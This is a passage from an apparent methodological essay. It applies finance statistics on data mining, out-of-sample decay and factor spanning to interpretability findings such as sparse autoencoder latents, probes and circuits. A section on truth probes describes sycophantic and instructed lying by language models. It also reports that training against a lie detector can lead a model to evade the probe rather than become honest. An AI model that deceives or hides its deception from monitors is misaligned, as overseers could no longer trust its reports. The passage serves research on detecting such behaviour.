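They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens were ones that activated the latent. The score was the probability that the language model would rate a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

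In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. The control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other than to the control on measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found that these scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The risk that random networks will score high therefore depends on the model and the data.

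A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input isn't random. Suppose that the input x is a sparse mixture of features z, each with its own direction in a matrix D, plus a little noise:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives WDz plus altered noise. This is still a mixture of the same features in new directions, so an SAE may be able to find them. Real networks also have nonlinear layers. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could make even unstructured input easier to reconstruct from a few parts. They leave open whether preserving the input's features or adding this kind of structure matters more in language models.

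The control corresponds to the ticker strategies, since it removes nearly all the usable information. The other random networks are more like the accounting search, which also uses informative data without any insight. An investor can use a mined accounting ratio if it keeps predicting returns. But a latent from a random network that reliably detects a word is evidence only about the text, not about what a network learns in training.

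The descriptions of these latents can be more abstract than the text the latents respond to. In one random network, a latent's top examples all contained the word "tasks", and the language model described it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs. Another was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, and was described as representing people or entities with authority over something. Trained models had the same problem. One latent was most active on "Development" in the names of public bodies, but its description covered economic concepts, growth and business in general.

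### Where trained networks differ

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many different tokens activated each latent. They measured this by entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activation across its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

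In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It usually stayed low in the random models and was high throughout in the control. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, though, because a latent that responds to unrelated words also has high entropy.

The two measures are more informative together. In random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description usually performed. The trained network also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions, so the descriptions had captured something those tokens shared. Researchers most want to find these latents, but they can't be seen in an average score. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have learned something from a trained network, not that they learn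 nothing from one.

The score may also be a poor measure of the SAE's quality. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents at a time, reconstruction was clearly worse, but the interpretability scores were about the same.

### Recovering known features

Comparing a finding with results from a random network tests whether training the network matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAEs themselves, first on artificial data whose underlying directions were known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so that every direction could in principle have its own latent.

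They measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

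Real features probably vary widely in how often they occur, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with some directions thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all common. With the frequencies they used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing almost every rare feature, including any that matter for safety.

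These recovery rates don't carry over directly to language models. The artificial features occurred independently, while real ones are often correlated. TopK also lost its clear advantage on real activations, where versions with random parts scored close to the fully trained one. The test does show that a dictionary of exactly the right size can reconstruct the data well even when most of its features are wrong.

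### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, nobody has an answer key. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had been partly prevented from learning, using layers from two trained language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They made three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: random, fixed weights determine what each latent responds to, but the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
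- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared the results on three common tests. The first was the auto-interpretability score, measured here as the share of correct predictions. The second was sparse probing, which takes the single latent that best separates examples of a concept and measures how well it classifies new ones. The third was causal editing. For example, a researcher might transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its residents' language. The score averages success at changing the country and preserving the language.

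In the headline results, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different restricted versions. These are the fuller results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2, using the starting directions that Korznikov and colleagues chose for each version:

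| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every test. Choosing the best of several baselines for each test inflates the baselines' apparent performance, just as choosing the best of many factors inflates a factor's. Across three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for reconstruction, even with only three training runs per version.

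The editing results are also less informative than they look. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would completely fail the first half of the task and succeed at the second. In the other two layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the restricted versions had hardly any improvement over 0.5 to match.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, too. Take a random direction r and a real feature f at right angles to it. The direction

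0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction, yet has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature would almost never lie within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent can still move a long way toward one. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room for this, editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. A modest amount of learned direction apparently goes a long way on these tests, or else the tests need very little.

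All three versions also leave one half of the SAE free to learn and use activations from a trained network, so they can't show that SAE features are false. But they do show that a score of 0.7 in probing or editing is weak evidence for any particular latent, because an SAE with largely arbitrary parts can score nearly as high. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new design.

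### A bound on false latents

Random baselines make it possible to adapt Andrew Chen's upper bound on the share of false factors. For latents, the baseline supplies the pass rate expected from luck:

false share ≤ (share of baseline latents that pass) / (share of trained latents that pass)

Here a "false" latent is one no better than those in the baseline. Korznikov and colleagues provide one real pass rate, with roughly 30% of the latents in a frozen-encoder SAE having interpretability scores above 0.7. The pass rate for trained latents can't exceed 100%, so the bound at this threshold is at least 30%.

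A refinement like Storey's also uses the latents that fail. Suppose 90% of trained latents pass (an invented figure). The simple bound is 30% / 90%, or 33%. But 70% of baseline latents fail and only 10% of trained ones do, so at most 10% / 70%, or 14%, of all trained latents can be like those in the baseline. Multiplying the two bounds gives a tighter one of about 5%.

The other rows below are invented and loosely modelled on Heap and colleagues' finding that trained and random networks differ mainly in latents that respond to many different tokens.

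| Baseline and requirement | Baseline latents that pass | Trained latents that pass | Simple bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder: score above 0.7 | 30% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| Random network: accurate description | 80% | 82% | 98% | 88% |
| Random network: accurate description and many different tokens | 4% | 30% | 13% | 10% |

A bound of 98% means that the requirement can't separate 98% of the latents from latents in a random network. It doesn't mean that those latents are false. With a stricter requirement, fewer latents pass, but each one that does is better evidence that the network has learned something.

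The bound is valid only if worthless latents in the trained network's dictionary pass no more often than the baseline latents, which may not hold. A random network might produce mostly single-word latents with easy descriptions, which would make the bound needlessly high. But if the trained network produced another kind of spurious latent that was even easier to describe, the bound would be too low. Comparing several baselines would help, because a bound that stays low against all of them depends less on any one assumption.

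### Ranking a network among random ones

For a single finding, such as a probe's accuracy, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on many random networks and see where the trained one ranks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a Monte Carlo p-value, meaning one that comes from repeated random draws. With B random networks, it is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

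If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks. The 1 added to the numerator counts the trained network itself, so the p-value can never be zero. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, with 20 random networks and about 1% with 100.

That is enough for one hypothesis but not for a large dictionary. A Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents at the 5% level would require at least 655,359 random networks. It takes less computation to record only the best-scoring latent from each random network and compare the trained network's latents with those.

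The researchers tried the test on three sets of probes, comparing each set with 100 random networks. The first set predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. With only 1,000 sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small advantage. The trained model did show a rising advantage in the later layers.

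In the second, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random models. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it. A probe that beats random guessing shows that the information is present, but the probe must also beat one on a random network to provide evidence that training contributed to that information.

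The third set tested a claim that language models develop a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but much of the information about location was in the embeddings before any layer had processed them.

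### Matching the comparison to the claim

The map example used trained embeddings because the claim was about what the layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether training the model had any effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including shuffled labels, partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. A rotation is useful for testing a claim that individual neurons are meaningful, because it mixes the neurons together while leaving the information intact. It wouldn't help test an ordinary linear probe, which would work just as well on the rotated activations.

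Some claims don't need to be tested against a random network. If a probe is only meant to flag toxic messages, it doesn't matter whether training created the information it uses. A better comparison would be a simple classifier that counts words. If the probe does no better than that classifier, there is little reason to look inside the network.

For circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names the 2024 hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of what it recommends. Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits of the same size can unfairly favour the discovered one. Suppose a search tries 10,000 equally worthless circuits and keeps the one with the best score. About 99% of the time, that circuit would beat all 100 circuits in a new random sample on the same examples, giving a p-value of about 1%. For a fair comparison, the researcher should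 run the same search on each random network and compare the best circuit from each with the discovered one.

Random comparisons can also separate what a probe can read from what the network uses. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) did this with a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of the price swings that option prices imply. The researchers first found five groups of SAE latents that recurred when they changed the random seed. The groups represented moneyness (an option's strike price relative to the asset's current price), interest rates, the asset's price, and the slope and curvature of earlier volatility. Probes could also read several of these quantities from the latents, explaining 27% to 49% of their variation in new data.

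The researchers then intervened on the latents and compared the effects with those of randomly chosen latents. The moneyness latents had 4.49 times the effect of random ones. None of the other four groups had a larger effect than random latents. A combination of moneyness and earlier slope also passed, with a p-value of 3.0%, though that would fail a Bonferroni correction for even two combinations.

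Despite these results, the network may use the other four quantities. The random latents came from the same dictionary, and some of them probably matter too. In a small network where most latents have some effect, a latent can be useful without having more effect than the average one.

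## Decay outside the original sample

Comparisons with mined ratios and random networks mostly reuse the data behind the original finding. Another check is to repeat the test on data that nobody used to find or choose the result. If luck inflated a factor's return or a latent's correlation, the new estimate should be smaller. Economists have done this for most well-known predictors, and returns typically fell by about half. They disagree about how much of the fall is due to luck, because investors trading on the published research can also lower returns.

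### After the sample and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. In the original samples, the average long-short portfolio earned 0.58% a month. Compared with this, returns were 26% lower in the months between the end of the sample and publication (56 on average) and 58% lower after publication.

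Statistical bias, meaning luck and selective reporting, should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, because later months had no influence on what the economists reported. The first drop therefore includes all of the bias. But some investors may have learned of a predictor from a working paper or a conference, and their trading would have lowered its returns too:

26% = statistical bias + early trading

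58% = statistical bias + everything else that had lowered returns by then

Early trading can only add to the first drop, so statistical bias accounts for a drop of at most 26%. Other causes therefore account for at least 32 percentage points of the second drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute those points to trading by investors who learned about the predictor from the published paper.

Early trading may have been only a small part of the first drop. On average, the papers appeared on SSRN, a site for working papers, 44 months after their samples ended, about a year before journal publication. But returns barely fell in the first twelve months after the samples ended, which is hard to explain by luck alone. Estimates for single years are noisy. Chen and Zimmermann put the standard error of even the 26% at about 10 percentage points, so the bias could be anywhere from zero to 46%.

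Investors do seem to have traded on the papers, because other changes followed publication that luck in the original sample wouldn't cause. Trading volume rose in the stocks that the predictors selected, and short selling shifted further toward the stocks predicted to have low returns. A predictor's returns also became more correlated with those of published predictors and less correlated with those of unpublished ones, as if the same investors had started trading all the published ones.

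Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which may have lowered returns on every predictor. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average predictor in the same month. The drops were then 31% and 53%, so the gap between them narrowed from 32 percentage points to 22.

### Before the sample began

Nobody can trade on a paper that doesn't exist yet, so older data separate luck from trading more cleanly. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018), in *The History of the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, collected company accounts from Moody's manuals for 1918 to 1970. This let them follow 36 accounting-based predictors back as far as 1926. In their simplest forms, the usual explanations for a predictor's returns make different predictions:

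| Explanation | Before the sample | After the sample | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Low | Low | Low |
| Mispricing that traders correct | As high or higher | High until traders learn of it | Low |
| Reward for risk | Same | Same | Same |

Mispricing should be at least as strong in older data because higher trading costs made pricing errors harder to correct. Trading costs in the 1920s were almost twice those of the 1960s.

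The average predictor earned 0.29% a month in its original sample, but only 0.08% before it and 0.09% after it. In the older data, 28 of the 36 predictors had insignificant average returns, including the profitability and investment factors that Fama and French had added to their model. These two factors earned 0.27% and 0.40% a month in the original samples, but −0.01% and 0.06% from 1926 to 1962. Linnainmaa and Roberts conclude that most accounting-based predictors are probably products of data mining.

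A pattern can be real in one era and absent in another. Predictors based on physical investment, such as inventories, worked before the original sample periods but not after them. Predictors based on sales and earnings worked after those periods but not before. The change coincided with companies' shift from physical to intangible assets.

To see whether changes in the economy could explain the results, Linnainmaa and Roberts looked at the years between 1963 and the start of each study's sample. Returns in those years were only about half as high as in the sample. Economic changes could explain this only if there had been many of them, each affecting a different accounting measure just as the sample used to study it began.

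The size of the drop also depends on the measure. Average returns were 72% lower in the period before the original samples, but only 36% lower after adjustment for Fama and French's three factors. Luck alone can't easily explain a 72% drop if it accounts for at most 26% of the typical predictor's return, even allowing for the standard error. The two studies may differ only because they used different predictors and portfolios, but it seems more likely that luck and real changes both contributed to the drop.

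The older data also provide a test of the t-statistic hurdle of 3.0 that Harvey and colleagues recommended. After the three-factor adjustment, 17 of the 36 predictors passed the hurdle in their original samples. Of these, 10 (59%) were also significant in the older data, compared with 6 (32%) of the 19 that missed the hurdle. The hurdle selected better predictors, but with many errors in both directions.

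### Competing causes of decay

Falck, Rej and Thesmar tried to predict which strategies would weaken most in *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021). They rebuilt 72 strategies and found that Sharpe ratios fell by 43% after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in decay, with newer strategies decaying more. This may be because later economists searched harder for strategies or because later investors reacted faster to them.

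Signs of overfitting explained another 15%: the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, and how much its Sharpe ratio changed when the researchers removed some stocks or the most influential 0.1% of observations. Measures of how easily investors could trade the strategy explained almost nothing more. The original t-statistic only weakly predicted decay, so an interpretability researcher might learn more by removing the few most influential prompts and recalculating the result than by looking at its t-statistic.

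Rising market liquidity may also explain some of the decay. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014), in *Have capital market anomalies attenuated in the recent era of high liquidity*, found that returns on a strategy combining prominent anomalies roughly halved after decimalisation in 2001, when American exchanges switched to quoting prices in cents. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, attribute most of the decay to increases in liquidity and a smaller part to publication.

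The mined accounting ratios also suggest that decay doesn't require publication. Chen and colleagues found that these ratios weakened about as much as published predictors, even though investors could not have learned of most of the ratios from a paper.

Still, a predictor's long-short return can weaken without the predictor becoming less informative. *Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026) examined 34 accounting predictors using stock returns in the three days around each company's disclosure of its accounts. Before a predictor was published, prices drifted after the disclosure, but once it was published, most of the adjustment came within days of the disclosure.

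Suppose a company releases its annual report on 9 March and its stock price rises that month. A standard test, which waits until the end of June to buy the stock, would miss the rise. The predictor would seem to have decayed even though investors were now using it. On average, the three-day price reaction to annual reports grew stronger. Luck in the original samples can't explain this, because the original studies hadn't examined those returns. For some predictors, though, the reaction stayed the same or reversed.

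### Choices made with hindsight

Even a test on later returns can contain hindsight. A strategy's alpha indicates how much an investor could improve the balance of return and risk by adding the strategy to a holding of the whole market. But the usual calculation of that improvement assumes the investor combines the two in the best proportion, which nobody knows until the period is over.

In *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) set each strategy's share of the portfolio using only data from before publication. Across 177 strategies, the average alpha after publication was then close to zero, with a t-statistic of 0.38, compared with 9.43 under the usual calculation. The typical strategy's best share fell from 62% before publication to 36% after it.

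The strategies may still be real despite this decay, and investors who combined many of them and shrank their estimates could have done well. A test isn't fully out-of-sample if a researcher uses the new data to set any part of it. An interpretability researcher makes this mistake by choosing a steering strength on the same prompts used to report results.

### What new data can mean for a network

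Economists can test a predictor on later years, earlier years or other countries. Researchers who study networks have more options, each suited to a different claim:

| What changes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| The prompts, drawn from the same source | The result didn't depend on luck in the first set of prompts |
| The topic, format or style of the prompts | The feature is as general as its label |
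| The language | The feature stands for a meaning, not for particular words |
| The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from later in training) | The finding survives further training |
| The network's training seed (its random starting point) | Training reliably produces the finding |
| The model | The finding applies to language models in general |

A researcher can reuse the same direction on new text, and often on a later checkpoint. In a network trained from a different starting point, the same list of numbers represents something else, so the researcher has to repeat the whole search and see whether it leads to a similar result.

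A failed test is evidence only against the claim it was suited to test. If a direction that tracks sentiment in film reviews doesn't work on restaurant reviews, it may still be a good detector of praise for films, but calling it a sentiment direction without qualification would be a mistake.

New text can also change a neuron's label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an early example, a 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The sentences that most activated a neuron had an obvious theme within one dataset, but those from another dataset suggested a different theme.

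In 2024, Tan and colleagues found comparable limits for steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The effect varied widely between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Many of the vectors still worked when the team changed the prompts' instructions, but some did not.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on each new dataset and found that rewording the prompts changed the circuits about as much as drawing new examples did. A stricter test would keep one circuit fixed and check whether it still reproduces the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues as evidence that circuits often fail to generalise.

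### Sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions

If SAE latents correspond to concepts that a model really uses, a probe built from a few of them should work well even when data is scarce or misleading, because it has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Most of the experiments used activations from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

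For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared this with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

They also chose the best method for each task on separate validation data before measuring it on the test data, because choosing on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more methods. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, so the difference in test performance showed what SAEs would contribute in practice.

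With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression |
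| Shifted text | 8 tasks with changes such as a new language or altered names | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

For wrong labels and shifted text, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in text translated from English into another language. Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents that the probe relied on most and had a language model rank their descriptions by relevance. It ranked a description about mentions of living rooms first and one about materials for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on the shifted text and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. Removing irrelevant latents therefore helped, but only slightly.

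These results compare tools and don't show that any particular latent is false. An SAE discards some of the information in the activations, which puts probes trained on its latents at a disadvantage even if every latent stands for a real concept. But the results count against the argument that latents must be the model's own concepts because they look interpretable. If they were, the SAE probes should have had an advantage in at least one of these conditions.

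Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 for probes that detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes that used several SAE latents could fit the training data but did worse than ordinary linear probes on requests from new sources. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

### Truth probes and unfamiliar lies

Generalisation matters most for probes meant to detect deception, because nobody can list in advance every way a model might deceive. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

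The same probes were almost useless on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. In the test of sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had named a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the other test, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies, because the model was expected to make false ones.

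A probe trained on this second kind of lying had an AUC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, which is worse than guessing because the labels for true and false were largely reversed.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it performed well on all of them. They conclude that the model has general truth directions and that probes trained on narrow data miss them. This is a good reason not to treat a failed transfer as proof that no general direction exists. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test. To estimate how it would do on an unfamiliar kind, researchers would have to leave one kind out of training at a time and test the probe on that kind.

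They also found a measure of similarity between two probes that predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. The ordinary cosine similarity managed only 0.56. For probes with directions a and b, it is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Written out, this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the two probes was trained for that test, so a probe that gives similar scores will naturally do well too. The measure helps to explain transfer after the fact, but it can't warn about an unknown kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe for that kind.

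*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates one reason for such failures. In its task, a model holds a secret bit (0 or 1) and must report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases may learn to detect the required answer instead of the true one. With a rival, the required answer is always false, so such a probe gets the bit wrong every time.

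Across four models, truth probes trained only on honest cases had an average AUC of 0.376 outside their training setting. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases could still recover the truth, reaching an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer, where the honest-only probes scored near zero. Ten times as many honest examples wouldn't have helped, because the true answer and the model's stated answer are the same in every honest case. The study also cites deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which were trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new deceptive scenarios.

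A direction that generalises well may still have little influence on the model. When Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations, the directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly less accurate.

### Retraining in place of trading

A network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same prompt no matter how many people have read about it, so publication can't weaken a feature the way trading can weaken a return predictor. If a result shrinks on new prompts from the same source by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is overfitting or selection. Economists can't draw the same conclusion from the 26% drop, because early trading on the findings may have caused part of it.

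Models do change, however, because companies usually train a base model on a large body of text and then train it further to behave as a chatbot. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to detect sycophantic lying. The AUC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama models they tested, which had 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the chatbot versions, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The extra training seems to have moved sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods in activation space. A company that relies on a probe should therefore test it again after every round of training.

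The closest equivalent to trading is training a model against a probe. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever a deception probe gives a high score. The model may become more honest, or it may come to represent deception in a way that the probe can't read. Cundy and Gleave found in 2025 that training with a lie detector can produce honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions. Either outcome would lower the probe's scores, so researchers need evidence that played no part in the training, such as questions with known answers, to tell them apart.

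### New data on demand

Harvey and colleagues preferred statistical corrections partly because a true out-of-sample test in finance takes years. To halve the standard error on the 26% drop from 10 points to 5, economists would need about four times as many months of data after each sample, or roughly 16 years instead of four. By then investors would have had time to read the papers, and the drop would no longer measure luck alone.

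For a network, the same test may take an afternoon. In the film-review example, the best of 32,768 worthless latents would typically have a correlation with sentiment of about 0.24. On 300 new reviews, its correlation would probably fall within 0.11 of zero, while a latent whose true correlation was 0.24 would nearly always pass this second test. The researcher would not need to correct for the other 32,767 latents, because the second test would cover only one latent, chosen in advance.

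This stops working if a researcher adjusts a direction after each failure and retests it on the same prompts, because those prompts have then become part of the search. Even with new prompts each time, every attempt gives a worthless direction another chance to pass, so readers need to know how many attempts were made.

New prompts can also be very similar to the old ones. Ying and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write most of their true and false statements. If the false statements shared a pattern of wording, another thousand from the same model would probably share it, and a probe that had learned the pattern would pass again. Statements written by people or by an unrelated model would be a better test.

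## Whether many findings are the same finding

A finding can hold up on new data and still duplicate something already known. If one team reports a "sentiment" direction and another reports a "praise" direction, both may pass every test because they are nearly the same direction. Economists often have this problem because there are dozens of reasonable ways to measure whether a stock is cheap. They have developed tests to measure what a new factor adds to the known ones.

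### The spanning test

A spanning test is a regression of the new factor's monthly returns on the returns of known factors:

new factor = α + β₁ × (known factor 1) + β₂ × (known factor 2) + … + noise

The βs measure how much the new factor moves with each known one. The intercept, α, is the part of its average return that those movements don't explain. If α is zero, an investor could have earned the same average return by holding the known factors in the right proportions. Economists then say the known factors span the new one.

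*Taming the Factor Zoo* (Feng, Giglio and Xiu, 2020) gives the example of Heston and Sadka's 2008 seasonality factor. Its α relative to Fama and French's three factors has a t-statistic of 2.06, so it looks like a discovery. But its returns have a correlation of 0.63 with those of momentum, which is not one of the three factors. When momentum is added to the regression, the t-statistic falls to −0.87. An author who can choose the benchmark therefore has another way to make a factor look significant.

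The intercept also determines how much the new factor can improve a portfolio. If S is the highest Sharpe ratio available from a set of factors and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

S²(known and new) = S²(known) + (α/σ)²

Suppose a known factor and a new one each have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Combining them raises the ratio to 0.71 if their returns are uncorrelated, but only to 0.53 if the correlation is 0.8.

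Correlations with individual factors can still be misleading. An equal mix of nine uncorrelated, equally volatile factors has a correlation of only 0.33 with each of them, even though the nine span it completely. A highly correlated factor can also add a lot. If an existing factor has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, adding one with a ratio of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first would raise the best combined ratio to 0.97.

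### Double selection

A spanning test is easy with three or four known factors, but with 135, an ordinary regression has too many coefficients to estimate well. Feng and colleagues therefore choose the controls mechanically, using a method called double selection. They also depart slightly from a spanning test by testing whether the new factor helps to explain the average returns of hundreds of other portfolios, because a factor can earn a high return merely by being correlated with one that matters.

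The method starts from covariances, which measure how much each portfolio moves with each factor. It uses the LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero:

1. Use a LASSO to predict the portfolios' average returns from their covariances with the known factors. Keep the factors with nonzero coefficients.
2. Use another LASSO to predict the portfolios' covariances with the new factor from their covariances with the known factors. Keep the factors with nonzero coefficients here too.
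3. Run an ordinary regression of average returns on the covariances with the new factor and with every factor kept in either step. Test the new factor's coefficient.

Step 2 guards against an error that can easily occur in step 1. The LASSO drops factors that add little to a prediction, including some with small but real effects. Suppose it drops an old factor, and the portfolios' exposures to that factor and the new one have a correlation of 0.9. The estimate for the new factor would then include about 90% of the old one's effect, even if the new factor contributed nothing. Step 2 restores the old factor because the exposures to the two are so similar.

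Feng and colleagues used 750 portfolios and returns from 1976 to 2017 to test 15 factors from 2012 to 2016 against 135 older ones. The number that passed depended heavily on the controls:

| Controls | New factors significant at 5% |
|---|---|
| Fama and French's three factors | 6 of 15 |
| Factors from step 1 only | 1 of 15 |
| Factors from steps 1 and 2 | 5 of 15 |
| All 135 older factors | 1 of 15 |

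Only two of the new factors pass both with Fama and French's controls and with those chosen by double selection, so the choice of controls affects which factors pass as well as how many.

The LASSO's choice of factors was unstable. Feng and colleagues repeated step 1 with 200 random seeds, which changed how the procedure split the data to set its penalty. Only the size factor appeared in more than 70% of the models, and most factors appeared in between 1% and 20%, so it would be a mistake to treat any one model's list as the true set of factors. The final tests were more stable, particularly for profitability and investment.

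They also imagined that economists had applied double selection every year since 1994, testing each new factor against those already published. Only 17 factors would have counted as useful, out of 125 by the numbering in their list. About six of 125 would pass a 5% test by chance if none were useful, so even the 17 may include some false ones. *Taming the Option Factor Zoo* (2026), which applies double selection to 20 factors from option markets, gives the same warning about its own results.

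### Themes and spanned anomalies

Jensen and colleagues used a hierarchical model that estimates each factor partly from data on related factors. They sorted their 153 factors into 13 themes with an algorithm that groups factors with similar returns. The value theme, for example, contains many ratios of an accounting figure to a company's price. In their 2021 draft, they built one portfolio for each theme and combined the 13 in the best proportions. Ten themes had significantly positive weights, while profitability, investment and size did not.

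In *Factors or Fake?*, Chib, Xiao and Zhao (2025) found more duplication in the same 153 factors. They reversed the usual test, so a discovery means finding that a benchmark spans a factor. They reason that a better benchmark might span a factor that another does not, so nobody can prove a factor is new without knowing the true model.

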